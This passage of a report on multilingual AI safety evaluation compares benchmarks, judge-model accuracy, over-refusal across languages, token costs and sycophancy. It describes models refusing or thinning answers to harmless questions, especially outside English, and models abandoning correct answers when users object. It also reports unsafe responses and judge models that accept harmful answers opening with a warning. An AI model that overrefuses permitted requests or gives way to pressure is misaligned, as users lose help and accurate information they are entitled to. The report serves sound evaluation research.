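*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined the methods on a large scale. Its 45,000 items in 12 languages include native text, much of it from forums and social media, translations of English tests, and translations adapted to the local culture. For the adapted items, a model or Google Translate produced a first version, a model checked whether it kept the harmful intent and suited the culture, and a model revised the weak ones before people reviewed them. In a sample, plain machine translation had error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, which the full process cut to 12% and 3%. The rates for plain machine translation are far higher than MultiJail's 11%, perhaps because the checkers also looked for cultural fit.

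Ning and colleagues gave each model a vulnerability score in each language, where a lower score means the model is safer. Half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions about recognising harmful content and half from the model's own answers to requests, so it is not an unsafe response rate. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | English | Arabic | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali |
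|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.95 | 6.97 | 5.93 | 28.27 | 24.00 |
| GPT-4o | 15.60 | 18.91 | 18.64 | 30.47 | 24.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.67 | 34.48 | 33.63 | 30.17 | 31.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.70 | 33.16 | 38.68 | 34.28 | 47.02 |

Ning and colleagues write that most models did significantly better in English than in other languages. But in their full results, English was the safest of the 12 languages for only four of the nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored as safest in Thai, but it was also unusually quick to treat harmless Thai requests as harmful, so its result there partly reflects general caution.

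These scores are hard to compare across languages because the questions differ. Claude and GPT-4o both did worst in Hungarian, a medium-resource language, possibly because the Hungarian questions were harder. But harder questions should also have lowered the scores of Gemini and Llama, which did about as well in Hungarian as in English. A translated test reduces this uncertainty because it is meant to ask the same questions in every language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing collection is at once natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous requests.

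### Judge models and human graders

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the largest public comparison of judge models with human graders across languages, working with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The group first reported results in June 2025. The institutes prepared over 6,000 new translations and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. A judge model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them again.

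Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The institutes don't reveal which model was which. Other languages mostly scored slightly lower than English and stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the highest-scoring other language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. In English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese, they disagreed on at most 5% of answers. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Some graders were probably stricter than others.

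Japan's institute published its grades for 400 answers from each model, all to the same Japanese requests.

| | Human graders | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unacceptable answers | 81 | 41 |
| Model 1, refusals | 152 | 67 |
| Model 2, unacceptable answers | 30 | 11 |
| Model 2, refusals | 224 | 150 |

The judge never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted, so all its mistakes about acceptability made the models look safer. The graders marked 20% of Model 1's answers as unacceptable, while the judge marked only 10%. That ten-point error is about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The graders could also see the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which probably made the two agree more.

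Across languages, the judge's most common error was to accept answers that gave harmful help because they opened with a warning. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer, and Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. The judge's errors therefore depend partly on how people politely decline in each language, so they would not cancel out in a comparison between Farsi and English.

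Models also didn't always answer in the user's language. In one Japanese test, 62% of a model's answers were in English. One model answered half of its Cantonese requests in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly measured answers in other languages.

Human grading also has limits. Many languages had only one or two graders, and Korean graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Local law also affected the grades. The Cantonese grader assessed answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a request meant to test copyright infringement became harmless. Still, the institutes attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

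Averages can hide differences even when the grading is right. In the joint exercise, overall scores in French and English were within about one point, but both models scored six to eight points higher in French on requests for private information and eight to ten points higher in English on resisting attempts to override their instructions. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models on the same items in 12 languages. Outside English, one refused too few harmful requests and the other refused too many harmless ones. A single safety score would have hidden this difference. An October 2026 study of 79 languages found that nine of ten models changed rank under equivalent scoring schemes.

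Newer judge models are better in some respects. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 on 300 responses, it agreed with two human graders 93% and 97% of the time on whether a response was safe. But the check covered only 30 responses per language, and the graders relied on Google Translate for most languages other than English. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the measured unsafe response rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini agreed with each other least in Javanese. This pattern suggests that the choice of judge affects results more in some languages than in others, which makes it matter more when comparing them.

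Judges do worse when they have to compare two answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) asked them to pick the safer answer or declare a tie, and only four judges beat trivial strategies such as always giving the same verdict. In French, Spanish and Urdu, human graders mostly saw a tie, and always answering "tie" beat every judge. This is a reason to doubt fine-grained rankings of models that are all fairly safe, though judges may still be able to spot a plainly dangerous answer.

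The language of the grading criteria can also affect scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports informal checks that used English criteria to grade answers to medical questions in Spanish. English answers often scored higher than Spanish ones, and translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish scores. Part of the apparent gap therefore came from grading Spanish answers against English criteria.

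The best recent judges rarely change their verdict when only the language changes. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) had three models judge whether answers to the same test questions were correct in English and 22 other languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, the cheaper Jev 93.4% and a Qwen model 85.7%. Jev fell furthest behind GPT-6.1 in low-resource languages. The questions were factual, and factual correctness is easier to judge than safety. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, as they would be if a judge accepted every harmful answer with a warning at the top in both English and Japanese.

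## Are harmless questions answered as fully in every language?

The strongest commercial models now answer factual questions almost as well in Swahili or Yoruba as in English, although cheaper models still do worse. The gaps are larger for harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some open models refuse such questions two or three times as often in other languages as in English, and their answers may be less informative.

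### Accuracy

Cohere's *Global MMLU*, a common measure of knowledge, is a human-verified set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages, on subjects including medicine and law. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, gives the scores of current Claude models in 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows six of these languages.

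| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Arabic | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The gaps between these scores look smaller than they would feel to a user. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba, and its wrong answers would rise from 10 in a hundred to 22. If Fable 5.2 answers 95% correctly in English, its wrong answers would rise only from 5 in a hundred to between 6 and 7. Haiku is the smallest of the four models, and a company building a free app for Yoruba speakers may well choose it for its price.

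Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, so a user on a faster setting may see a wider gap. It also excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, which made up at most 1.7% of the questions for any score. That maximum exceeds Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba. If the filters blocked more questions in Yoruba than in English, Yoruba speakers would get fewer answers, but the scores would not reflect this.

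Even so, the improvement over older models is large. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covered five older Claude models, which reached 53% to 80% of their English scores in Yoruba and 78% to 91% in Swahili. Those scores came from a different translation of the exam, so the comparison is rough, but Haiku 5.5 does better in Yoruba than the best of those five did.

An exam translated from English mostly tests knowledge that English texts cover well. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reports a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Odia and Malayalam. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%, close to its 94.0% average on Global MMLU. Its knowledge of Indian subjects is evidently good too, though we can't tell from an average over eleven languages how well it did in the weakest one.

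Choosing among listed answers is also easier than explaining something clearly. A model could pick the right paracetamol dose from a list and still explain it to a parent in stiff or confusing Swahili. *AfriGuard* found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote noticeably worse in African languages than in English.

Developers tend to report a single score for each test of longer answers on health and law. In Anthropic's testing, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, which grades 5,000 conversations with patients against criteria that experts wrote. On a test of legal work, it met 91% of the graders' criteria overall but met every criterion on only 19% of tasks. Neither result is broken down by language.

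### The price of an answer

Speakers of some languages also pay more for the same answer. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers build it from a sample of text, and letter sequences that are frequent in the sample get their own tokens. A common English word is therefore often a single token, while a word in a script that was rare in the sample may be split into many.

Companies that build on a commercial model usually pay by the token. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it came out in June 2026. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 600-token answer costs 3.2 cents. If another language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, the exchange costs 6.4 cents. A health service that handles a million such exchanges a month would pay $64,000 instead of $32,000.

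A company can avoid the extra cost by limiting the length of answers, but a limit of 600 tokens would give speakers of the second language half as much content. Long conversations in that language would also reach the model's memory limit sooner. Both problems make the assistant seem less helpful to users, though neither comes from how the model is disposed to behave.

### Measuring what safety training takes away

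Safety training may also make a model leave out part of an answer it could have given to a harmless question. Comparing its English and Korean answers can't establish this, since the Korean answer could be worse just because the model is worse at Korean.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, avoided this problem by comparing each of four open models with an "unaligned" version of itself that no longer refused requests but kept most of its knowledge and language skills. If a model is weak in Korean, both versions are, so a difference between their answers should come from safety training.

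Yoon and colleagues needed questions that deserved a full answer but sounded risky enough to make the model cautious. They drew 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, three English collections designed to provoke wrongful refusals. XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, giving 1,800 in six languages.

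A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then compared the two versions' answers to each question and decided which was more useful. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Its instructions told it to ignore safety policy and give no credit for refusing or moralising. The safety cost in a language L is the share of comparisons that the unaligned version wins:

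Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred in L)

The marginal cost is how much higher the cost is than in English:

Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

Two identical models would each win half the time, so a cost of 50% means that safety training made no overall difference to usefulness. A cost below 50%, such as 40%, means that the judge preferred the safety-trained version on balance, not that safety training spoiled 40% of the answers.

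The first row of the table gives each model's cost in English, averaged over the three collections. The other rows give marginal costs in percentage points. The Qwen3 figures are for the model with its thinking mode off, so it did not reason before answering.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
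| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |
| Average of the five | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of other languages "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost than English users". That is true of Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference on average, and with Qwen3 the cost is higher for English users. With 300 questions per language, chance could move a marginal cost by several points, so Llama's figures for individual languages mean little. The gaps for the other three models are too large and too regular to be chance.

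### How solid are the gaps?

The judge seems reliable enough for gaps of this size. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared nearly 100 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.63 and 0.66 in all three languages. Most disagreements were about whether a small difference should count as a tie. The native speaker and the judge picked opposite winners in only 20 of 292 comparisons.

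No native speaker checked the judge in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. Yoon and colleagues tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.2, on half the questions for three models and three languages. With this judge, the average gap with English fell from 12.7 points to 10.5 in Korean and from 9.6 to 7.9 in Thai, and was nearly unchanged in Chinese, at about 4. They also had the judge grade English translations of the answers, which hardly changed the average result.

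The unaligned versions are a bigger worry. Gemma's cost was below 50% in every language, so the judge generally preferred the safety-trained version, even though it refused more. Removing the refusals must have made Gemma's answers worse in other ways. If it worsened the English answers more than the Korean ones, the marginal cost in Korean would rise even if safety training affected both languages equally.

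There are signs that this happened. In English, the unaligned Gemma's answers were typically 29% shorter than the safety-trained version's, while in the other languages the two were about the same length. When Yoon and colleagues recalculated the costs using only pairs of similar length, Gemma's average marginal cost fell from 19.3 points to 13.3, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0.

A comparison of the two versions on 300 ordinary questions, which should not trigger any caution, found almost no average gap for Qwen2.5 (−0.1 points) but a gap of 6.2 points for Gemma. About a third of Gemma's gap on sensitive questions may therefore have little to do with safety. Qwen2.5 is more convincing evidence of a safety-related gap, except in Chinese, where its gap was slightly larger on ordinary questions than on sensitive ones.

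On standard tests of ability, by contrast, removing refusals usually lowered Gemma's scores slightly more in other languages than in English. That would reduce the aligned version's measured disadvantage in those languages, so it can't explain the gap. However, these tests mostly have short, checkable answers, so they wouldn't show a change in how much detail the model gives.

Safety training does not measurably worsen Qwen2.5's answers to ordinary questions in Thai, such as requests for a recipe. The problem is limited to questions about medicines, crime, sex, self-harm and other subjects where a cautious assistant might suspect harmful intent.

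### Refusals and thinner answers

Wrongful refusals are easier to interpret than costs because counting them doesn't require comparing the model with an unaligned version. The table shows how many of the 100 OR-Bench-Hard questions, which come from the most difficult collection, each safety-trained model refused. The Qwen3 figures are for its thinking mode. Yoon and colleagues also give refusal figures for French and Ukrainian.

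| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 |
| French | 33 | 23 | 46 | 15 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 19 | 39 | 52 | 9 |

Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused more often in every other language than in English, and Gemma refused over half of the questions in Vietnamese. The questions are deliberately borderline, so not every refusal is clearly wrong. For example, one asks how people in past conflicts made homemade explosives, and a careful assistant might reasonably answer only part of it. But the questions were the same in every language, so an assistant that answers one in English has little reason to refuse it in Vietnamese.

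Llama refused 33 questions in French, compared with 10 in English and seven in Thai, even though French has far more training text than Thai. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama treats Thai speakers comparatively well because Meta officially supports Thai in this model. But official support is evidently not enough, because Meta officially supports French too, and Llama's marginal cost in French is about 10 points, higher than in any of the five main languages.

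On this hardest collection, refusals explain most of the difference in lost usefulness between languages. Gemma's loss was 30 points higher in Vietnamese than in English, and it refused 31 more questions. Refusals explain much less of the difference on the two easier collections. Qwen2.5 refused nine XSTest questions each in English and Korean, yet its loss was 17.5 points higher in Korean. The judge must have found the Korean answers it did give less useful.

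To find out why, Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to categorize the judge's explanations for the cases in which both versions had answered. The judge most often preferred an answer because it offered more usable steps and examples or covered more of the subject. Accuracy and clarity were the next most common reasons. In one example, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test security cameras, and the judge slightly preferred the unaligned version's answer, which also mentioned testing the alarm connection and keeping records.

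Users would find this kind of loss harder to notice than a refusal, which would prompt them to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Someone who gets ten steps has no way of knowing that there could have been fourteen. A developer that monitors only refusals would also miss the loss.

The evidence that safety training causes the thinner answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals. It's hard to see why safety training would make a model leave out advice to keep records, and two answers from the same model can differ that much by chance. Chance differences should cancel out over hundreds of questions, but any side effects of removing the refusals would not. The judge was also instructed to look for specific and complete answers, so its explanations were likely to mention those qualities. It gave much the same mix of reasons in every language, so the reasons describe what makes an answer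 better but don't explain why Korean speakers get better answers less often.

### The double penalty

Yoon and colleagues report that in most of the languages they tested, assistants refuse fewer harmful requests and also answer harmless ones less fully, which they call a double penalty. If safety training involved a trade-off, assistants that refuse fewer harmful requests might answer harmless ones more fully.

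They measured protection by giving the safety-trained and unaligned versions the 315 harmful requests in MultiJail, which Zhang and colleagues also used. The safety gain is the unaligned version's unsafe response rate minus the safety-trained version's. A language suffers the double penalty if it has a smaller safety gain and a higher cost than English.

By this definition, the published figures show a double penalty in nine of the 20 combinations of model and language (four for Gemma, three for Llama and two for Qwen2.5). Some of the differences in protection are tiny. For example, Gemma's safety gain is less than one percentage point smaller in Chinese than in English, a difference of three of the 315 requests.

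The safety gain can also mislead. After safety training, Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers half as often in Thai as in English, and that rate is what matters to the public. Yet judged by safety gain, Thai counts as less protected, only because the unaligned version was less harmful in Thai to begin with. The table shows the unsafe response rates of the safety-trained models.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
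|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Chinese | 12.7% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| Vietnamese | 16.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 15.2% | 3.2% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Korean | 12.7% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Thai | 8.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 6.7% |

On these rates, eight of the 20 combinations have both weaker protection and a higher cost than English. Usually only one of the two differences is large. Llama gave unsafe answers twice as often in Vietnamese as in English, but its marginal cost was only 1.8 points and turned negative when Yoon and colleagues compared answers of similar length. Gemma had a marginal cost of 20 points in Vietnamese but gave only nine more unsafe answers than in English, 26 against 17. Llama's clearest case of both differences is Arabic, where its unsafe response rate was nearly double the English rate and its marginal cost was 4.6 points, or 6.9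 for answers of similar length.

Some users of some models therefore face the double penalty, but it is not the general rule. It may matter more that refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones are only loosely linked. Qwen2.5 was safer in Arabic than in English and also refused twice as many of the hardest harmless questions, which looks like ordinary excess caution. In Vietnamese, Gemma was less safe with harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. Making it more or less cautious would fix one of these problems and worsen the other, so it needs to get better at telling the two kinds of request apart in Vietnamese.

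Yoon and colleagues also argue that, for the same safety gain, models lose more helpfulness on harmless questions in other languages than in English, even when those languages have plenty of training text. Their main example is Chinese, where all four models had safety gains close to those in English. But only two of the four lost more helpfulness in Chinese than in English. The French refusals are better evidence for their point.

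### When a low cost is bad news

The cost of safety training for Qwen3 32B was 57.4% in English and 44.1% in Arabic, a marginal cost of −13.3 percentage points for Arabic speakers. Yoon and colleagues think the cost is lower in Arabic because Qwen3's safety training doesn't take effect outside English.

If safety training had no effect in Swahili, an assistant would answer the parent's question about paracetamol as fully as an unaligned version would, so its cost would be about 50%. It would also help the bomb-maker. A second assistant with excellent judgement might give the parent the same full answer but refuse the bomb-maker. Both would have the same cost, because it covers only harmless questions. Readers also need the unsafe response rate to tell the two assistants apart.

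The Korean results fit this explanation well. Qwen3 was less cautious in Korean than in English with both harmless and harmful requests. It refused only nine of the hardest harmless questions in Korean, compared with 17 in English, and gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests, compared with 6.7%. Something similar may happen in languages with much less training text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that requests in such languages are only weakly connected to the internal activity patterns that models associate with harm in English, though its evidence is correlational.

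Arabic fits poorly, even though its marginal cost is almost the same as Korean's. Of the 315 harmful requests, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 22 in Arabic and 21 each in English and Thai. If safety training were not taking effect in Arabic and Thai, we would expect more unsafe answers in those languages.

Nor can the Arabic cost of 44.1% be explained by safety training having no effect in that language. The two versions would then give equally useful answers, and the cost would be about 50%. Something must have made the safety-trained version's Arabic answers better than the unaligned version's. Removing the refusals may have damaged the unaligned version's answers, as it seems to have done with Gemma.

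Yoon and colleagues checked their method with an experiment that didn't involve removing anything. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller model that had learned only from raw text. Both received the same 60,000 multilingual examples of requests and answers. The only difference in their training data was that one then got another 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples, while the other got 20,000 safety examples, all in English.

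The results are in the same direction as those for Qwen3 32B. The cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because the small models often wrote it in broken form. The experiments differed most in Chinese, where the marginal cost was −16.4 points for the small model and −1.8 for the large one. Yoon and colleagues used no Chinese safety training in their own experiment, and they suggest that the developer, Alibaba, gave the large model plenty.

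This makes it less likely that the pattern in Qwen3 is a side effect of removing refusals. But the costs outside English are again well below 50%, so the English safety examples seem to have improved answers in other languages more than extra examples in those languages did. Perhaps the safety examples contained fuller answers for the model to imitate, in which case part of the low cost would reflect better answers.

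The experiment also used only the Qwen3 family, in which English has the highest cost. It supports the exception to the headline finding, but the finding itself still rests on Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with their refusals removed. Even within Qwen3, the result may depend on how the model is run. In a second set of figures for Qwen3 32B, apparently from its thinking mode, the marginal cost averages only about −1 point, and Chinese is about 6 points above English.

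### Assistants that outsiders can't test this way

The method works only on open models, since outsiders can't remove the safety training from ChatGPT or Claude. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. None of the languages in the study has as little text available as Somali or Yoruba. The questions were machine-translated from English, although native speakers rated 50 in Korean and 50 in Chinese at almost 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning.

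Other tests of wrongful refusal only partly fill these gaps. LinguaSafe includes Bengali, among other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that MORBench, which tests borderline but harmless requests, leaves out low-resource languages. Swahili speakers may also face extra refusals from filters, which Vajjala found were especially prone to false alarms in languages like Swahili.

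The newest commercial models probably refuse fewer harmless questions than the four in the study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive caveats, though OpenAI does not break that comparison down by language. Anthropic found almost no wrongful refusals when it tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages, but that test did not measure how complete the answers were.

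Developers could check whether their models give less complete answers in some languages. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version of its model, without safeguards, that the company uses in testing. Anthropic could compare this version's answers with the released model's in both Hindi and English. Yoon and colleagues caution that helpful-only versions may retain some safety training, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would still show whether safety training makes answers less complete in Hindi to a greater degree than in English. The company could publish the results without releasing the unsafe version.

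## Does the assistant give in to users more readily in some languages?

Some assistants do, but the languages in which they give in most vary from one assistant to another. One small model gave up correct answers six times as often in English as in Japanese. Other small models seem to side with the user more in languages with little training text. For GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model from 2026, the differences between six major languages were small enough that chance could explain most of them.

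### Giving way or not knowing

Suppose the parent brings up the neighbour's dose, and the assistant accepts it in Swahili but not in English. It may be more sycophantic in Swahili, or it may just have been less sure of the right dose.

Pokharel and Agrawal tell these apart by comparing each model's answers before and after the user objects and sorting every trial into one of four groups.

| | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
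|---|---|---|
| **First answer correct** | Robust | True sycophancy |
| **First answer wrong** | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

"Honest uncertainty" is a generous name, since a model that repeats a wrong answer after a challenge shows no sign of being uncertain.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. In each language they used the same 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and the same 100 from Global MMLU. The user objected to each answer in four separate trials:

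- by stating flatly that it was wrong;
- by saying that most people disagreed with it;
- by doubting it and asking whether the model was sure;
- by saying that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered.

Unlike the parent's objection, none of these included a different answer. The table shows the results of the TruthfulQA trials, averaged over the six languages.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
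|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and kept | 24.5% | 40.8% | 60.5% |
| Correct and abandoned | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.5% |
| Wrong and kept | 11.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Wrong and changed | 41.2% | 26.9% | 14.7% |

Llama and Qwen abandoned a correct answer in almost the same share of trials. But Llama's first answer was correct less often, so it abandoned about half of its correct answers, compared with just over a third for Qwen. In the largest group of Llama's trials, its first answer was already wrong, so training it to keep its first answer would do little for users in those trials.

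When the models changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct 40% to 45% of the time. A test that counted every change as sycophancy would have marked these corrections as failures.

### One model gives way most in English

The next table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answers on TruthfulQA.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.3% | 64.3% | 25.6% |
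| Spanish | 45.7% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| French | 46.5% | 45.9% | 23.8% |
| Russian | 52.6% | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Chinese | 48.1% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Japanese | 47.3% | 10.4% | 23.0% |

These rates leave out the questions a model got wrong at first. To find how often a user would see a correct answer disappear, multiply the rate by the model's initial accuracy. Qwen first answered 70% of the questions correctly in English and 60% in Japanese:

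English: 0.70 × 0.643 = 0.45

Japanese: 0.60 × 0.104 = 0.06

Qwen therefore abandoned a correct answer in about 45% of all English trials and 6% of Japanese ones. It kept a correct answer in 25% of English trials and 54% of Japanese ones. Qwen was less accurate in Japanese before users argued with it, but almost certainly more accurate afterwards. Even if every wrong English answer had become correct under pressure, English accuracy would have reached only 55%.

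Lucky guesses can't explain this. When a model answers fewer questions correctly, a larger share of its correct answers are probably guesses, which it should give up more easily. Guessing would therefore make Qwen look worse in Japanese.

The wording of the objections could matter more. Claude Opus 4.7 translated them, and two native speakers helped to check the five translations. A polite Japanese objection may put less pressure on a model than a blunt English one. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, found that a sophisticated tone made some open models defer more than a claim of expertise did. They also found significant differences between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese, so a single rate for "Spanish" may miss regional differences. But weak wording alone would have affected Llama and GPT-5.4 mini too, and they gave way almost as often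 in Japanese as in English after receiving the same Japanese objections as Qwen.

The result also holds on the second set of questions, Global MMLU, where Qwen abandoned 63% of its correct answers in English and 25% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini gave way most in English on TruthfulQA but most in Japanese on Global MMLU, at 30%. Pokharel and Agrawal put the margin of error on GPT's rates at four to five percentage points. But they treat the four objections to each question as independent. A model that gives way to one is probably more likely to give way to another, which would make the real margins wider. GPT's differences between languages may therefore be due to chance, but Qwen's gap is far too large for that.

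It is unclear why Qwen gives in to users most in English. Pokharel and Agrawal note that training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy by rewarding answers that users like. If developers do most of this training in English, a model could learn to please people more in English than in Japanese. Users of languages with less of this training would then be less exposed to sycophancy.

Each model tended to give in to users more readily in the languages where it was more accurate, but six languages are too few to establish a rule. In a more careful statistical analysis, only one of the six combinations of model and question set showed a clear link between accuracy and giving in.

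The models also differed in which kind of pressure made them give in most often. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% of its correct answers when the user flatly declared them wrong, but no more than 17% under any other kind of pressure. Llama gave in most often to the emotional appeal, and Qwen to the claim that most people disagreed. A test with only one kind of objection could therefore rank the models differently.

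### Languages with less training text

All six of those languages have plenty of training text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covered 38 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Khmer and Lao but no African ones. In each language, a user stated an opinion on one of 33 subjects, from diets to immigration, and invited the model to agree. The researchers gave each model two fixed replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, rather than having it write its own. They then calculated, word piece by word piece, which reply the model was more likely to produce. The table gives the share of cases in which the agreeing reply was more likely.

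| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-served languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues call the rise in low-resource languages universal, but Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M show almost no rise until the last column. An Indian company built Sarvam-M for Indian languages, and eleven of the 14 languages in the middle column are South Asian. Targeted training seems to have helped in those languages but not in Khmer or Burmese.

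The last column is hard to interpret. A model that couldn't read Khmer at all would be more or less guessing between the replies, so it might pick the agreeing one about half the time. Most of the rates for the least-served languages are near half. Shah and colleagues argue that their method avoids confusing sycophancy with incompetence because the model doesn't have to write anything. This prevents garbled answers, but the model still has to understand the question and both replies.

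On dangerous subjects, several models favoured the agreeing reply over 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, more than chance would produce. However, agreeing replies often restate the user's claim, and a model that understands little may assign a higher probability to repeated words. The study had no equivalent of Pokharel and Agrawal's first question, which tested each model's knowledge.

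Shah and colleagues attribute much of the rise to tokenizers that split words in these languages into many pieces. They measured the splitting by counting tokens between spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese writers don't put spaces between words, so the count would be high in those languages even with an excellent tokenizer.

Both studies include Qwen 2.5 7B, and their results for it may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. English and Japanese are both in Shah and colleagues' high-resource group, so the group's average could hide a large gap between them. The studies also measure different things, and a model can readily endorse opinions in Tamil while still defending a fact against an objection in Japanese.

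How often a model flatters users in Hindi can depend on whether researchers translate the questions literally or adapt them for Indian readers. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) gave four small open models 50 questions each in English and Hindi and asked them to choose between a principled answer and a flattering one. The models chose the flattering answer 12 to 16 percentage points more often in Hindi, with the largest gaps on requests for advice. Sattigeri also tested literal translations on one of them, a Qwen model built for programming. The figures imply that it chose no flattering answers in English, one in literal Hindi and eight in Hindi adapted to Indian settings.

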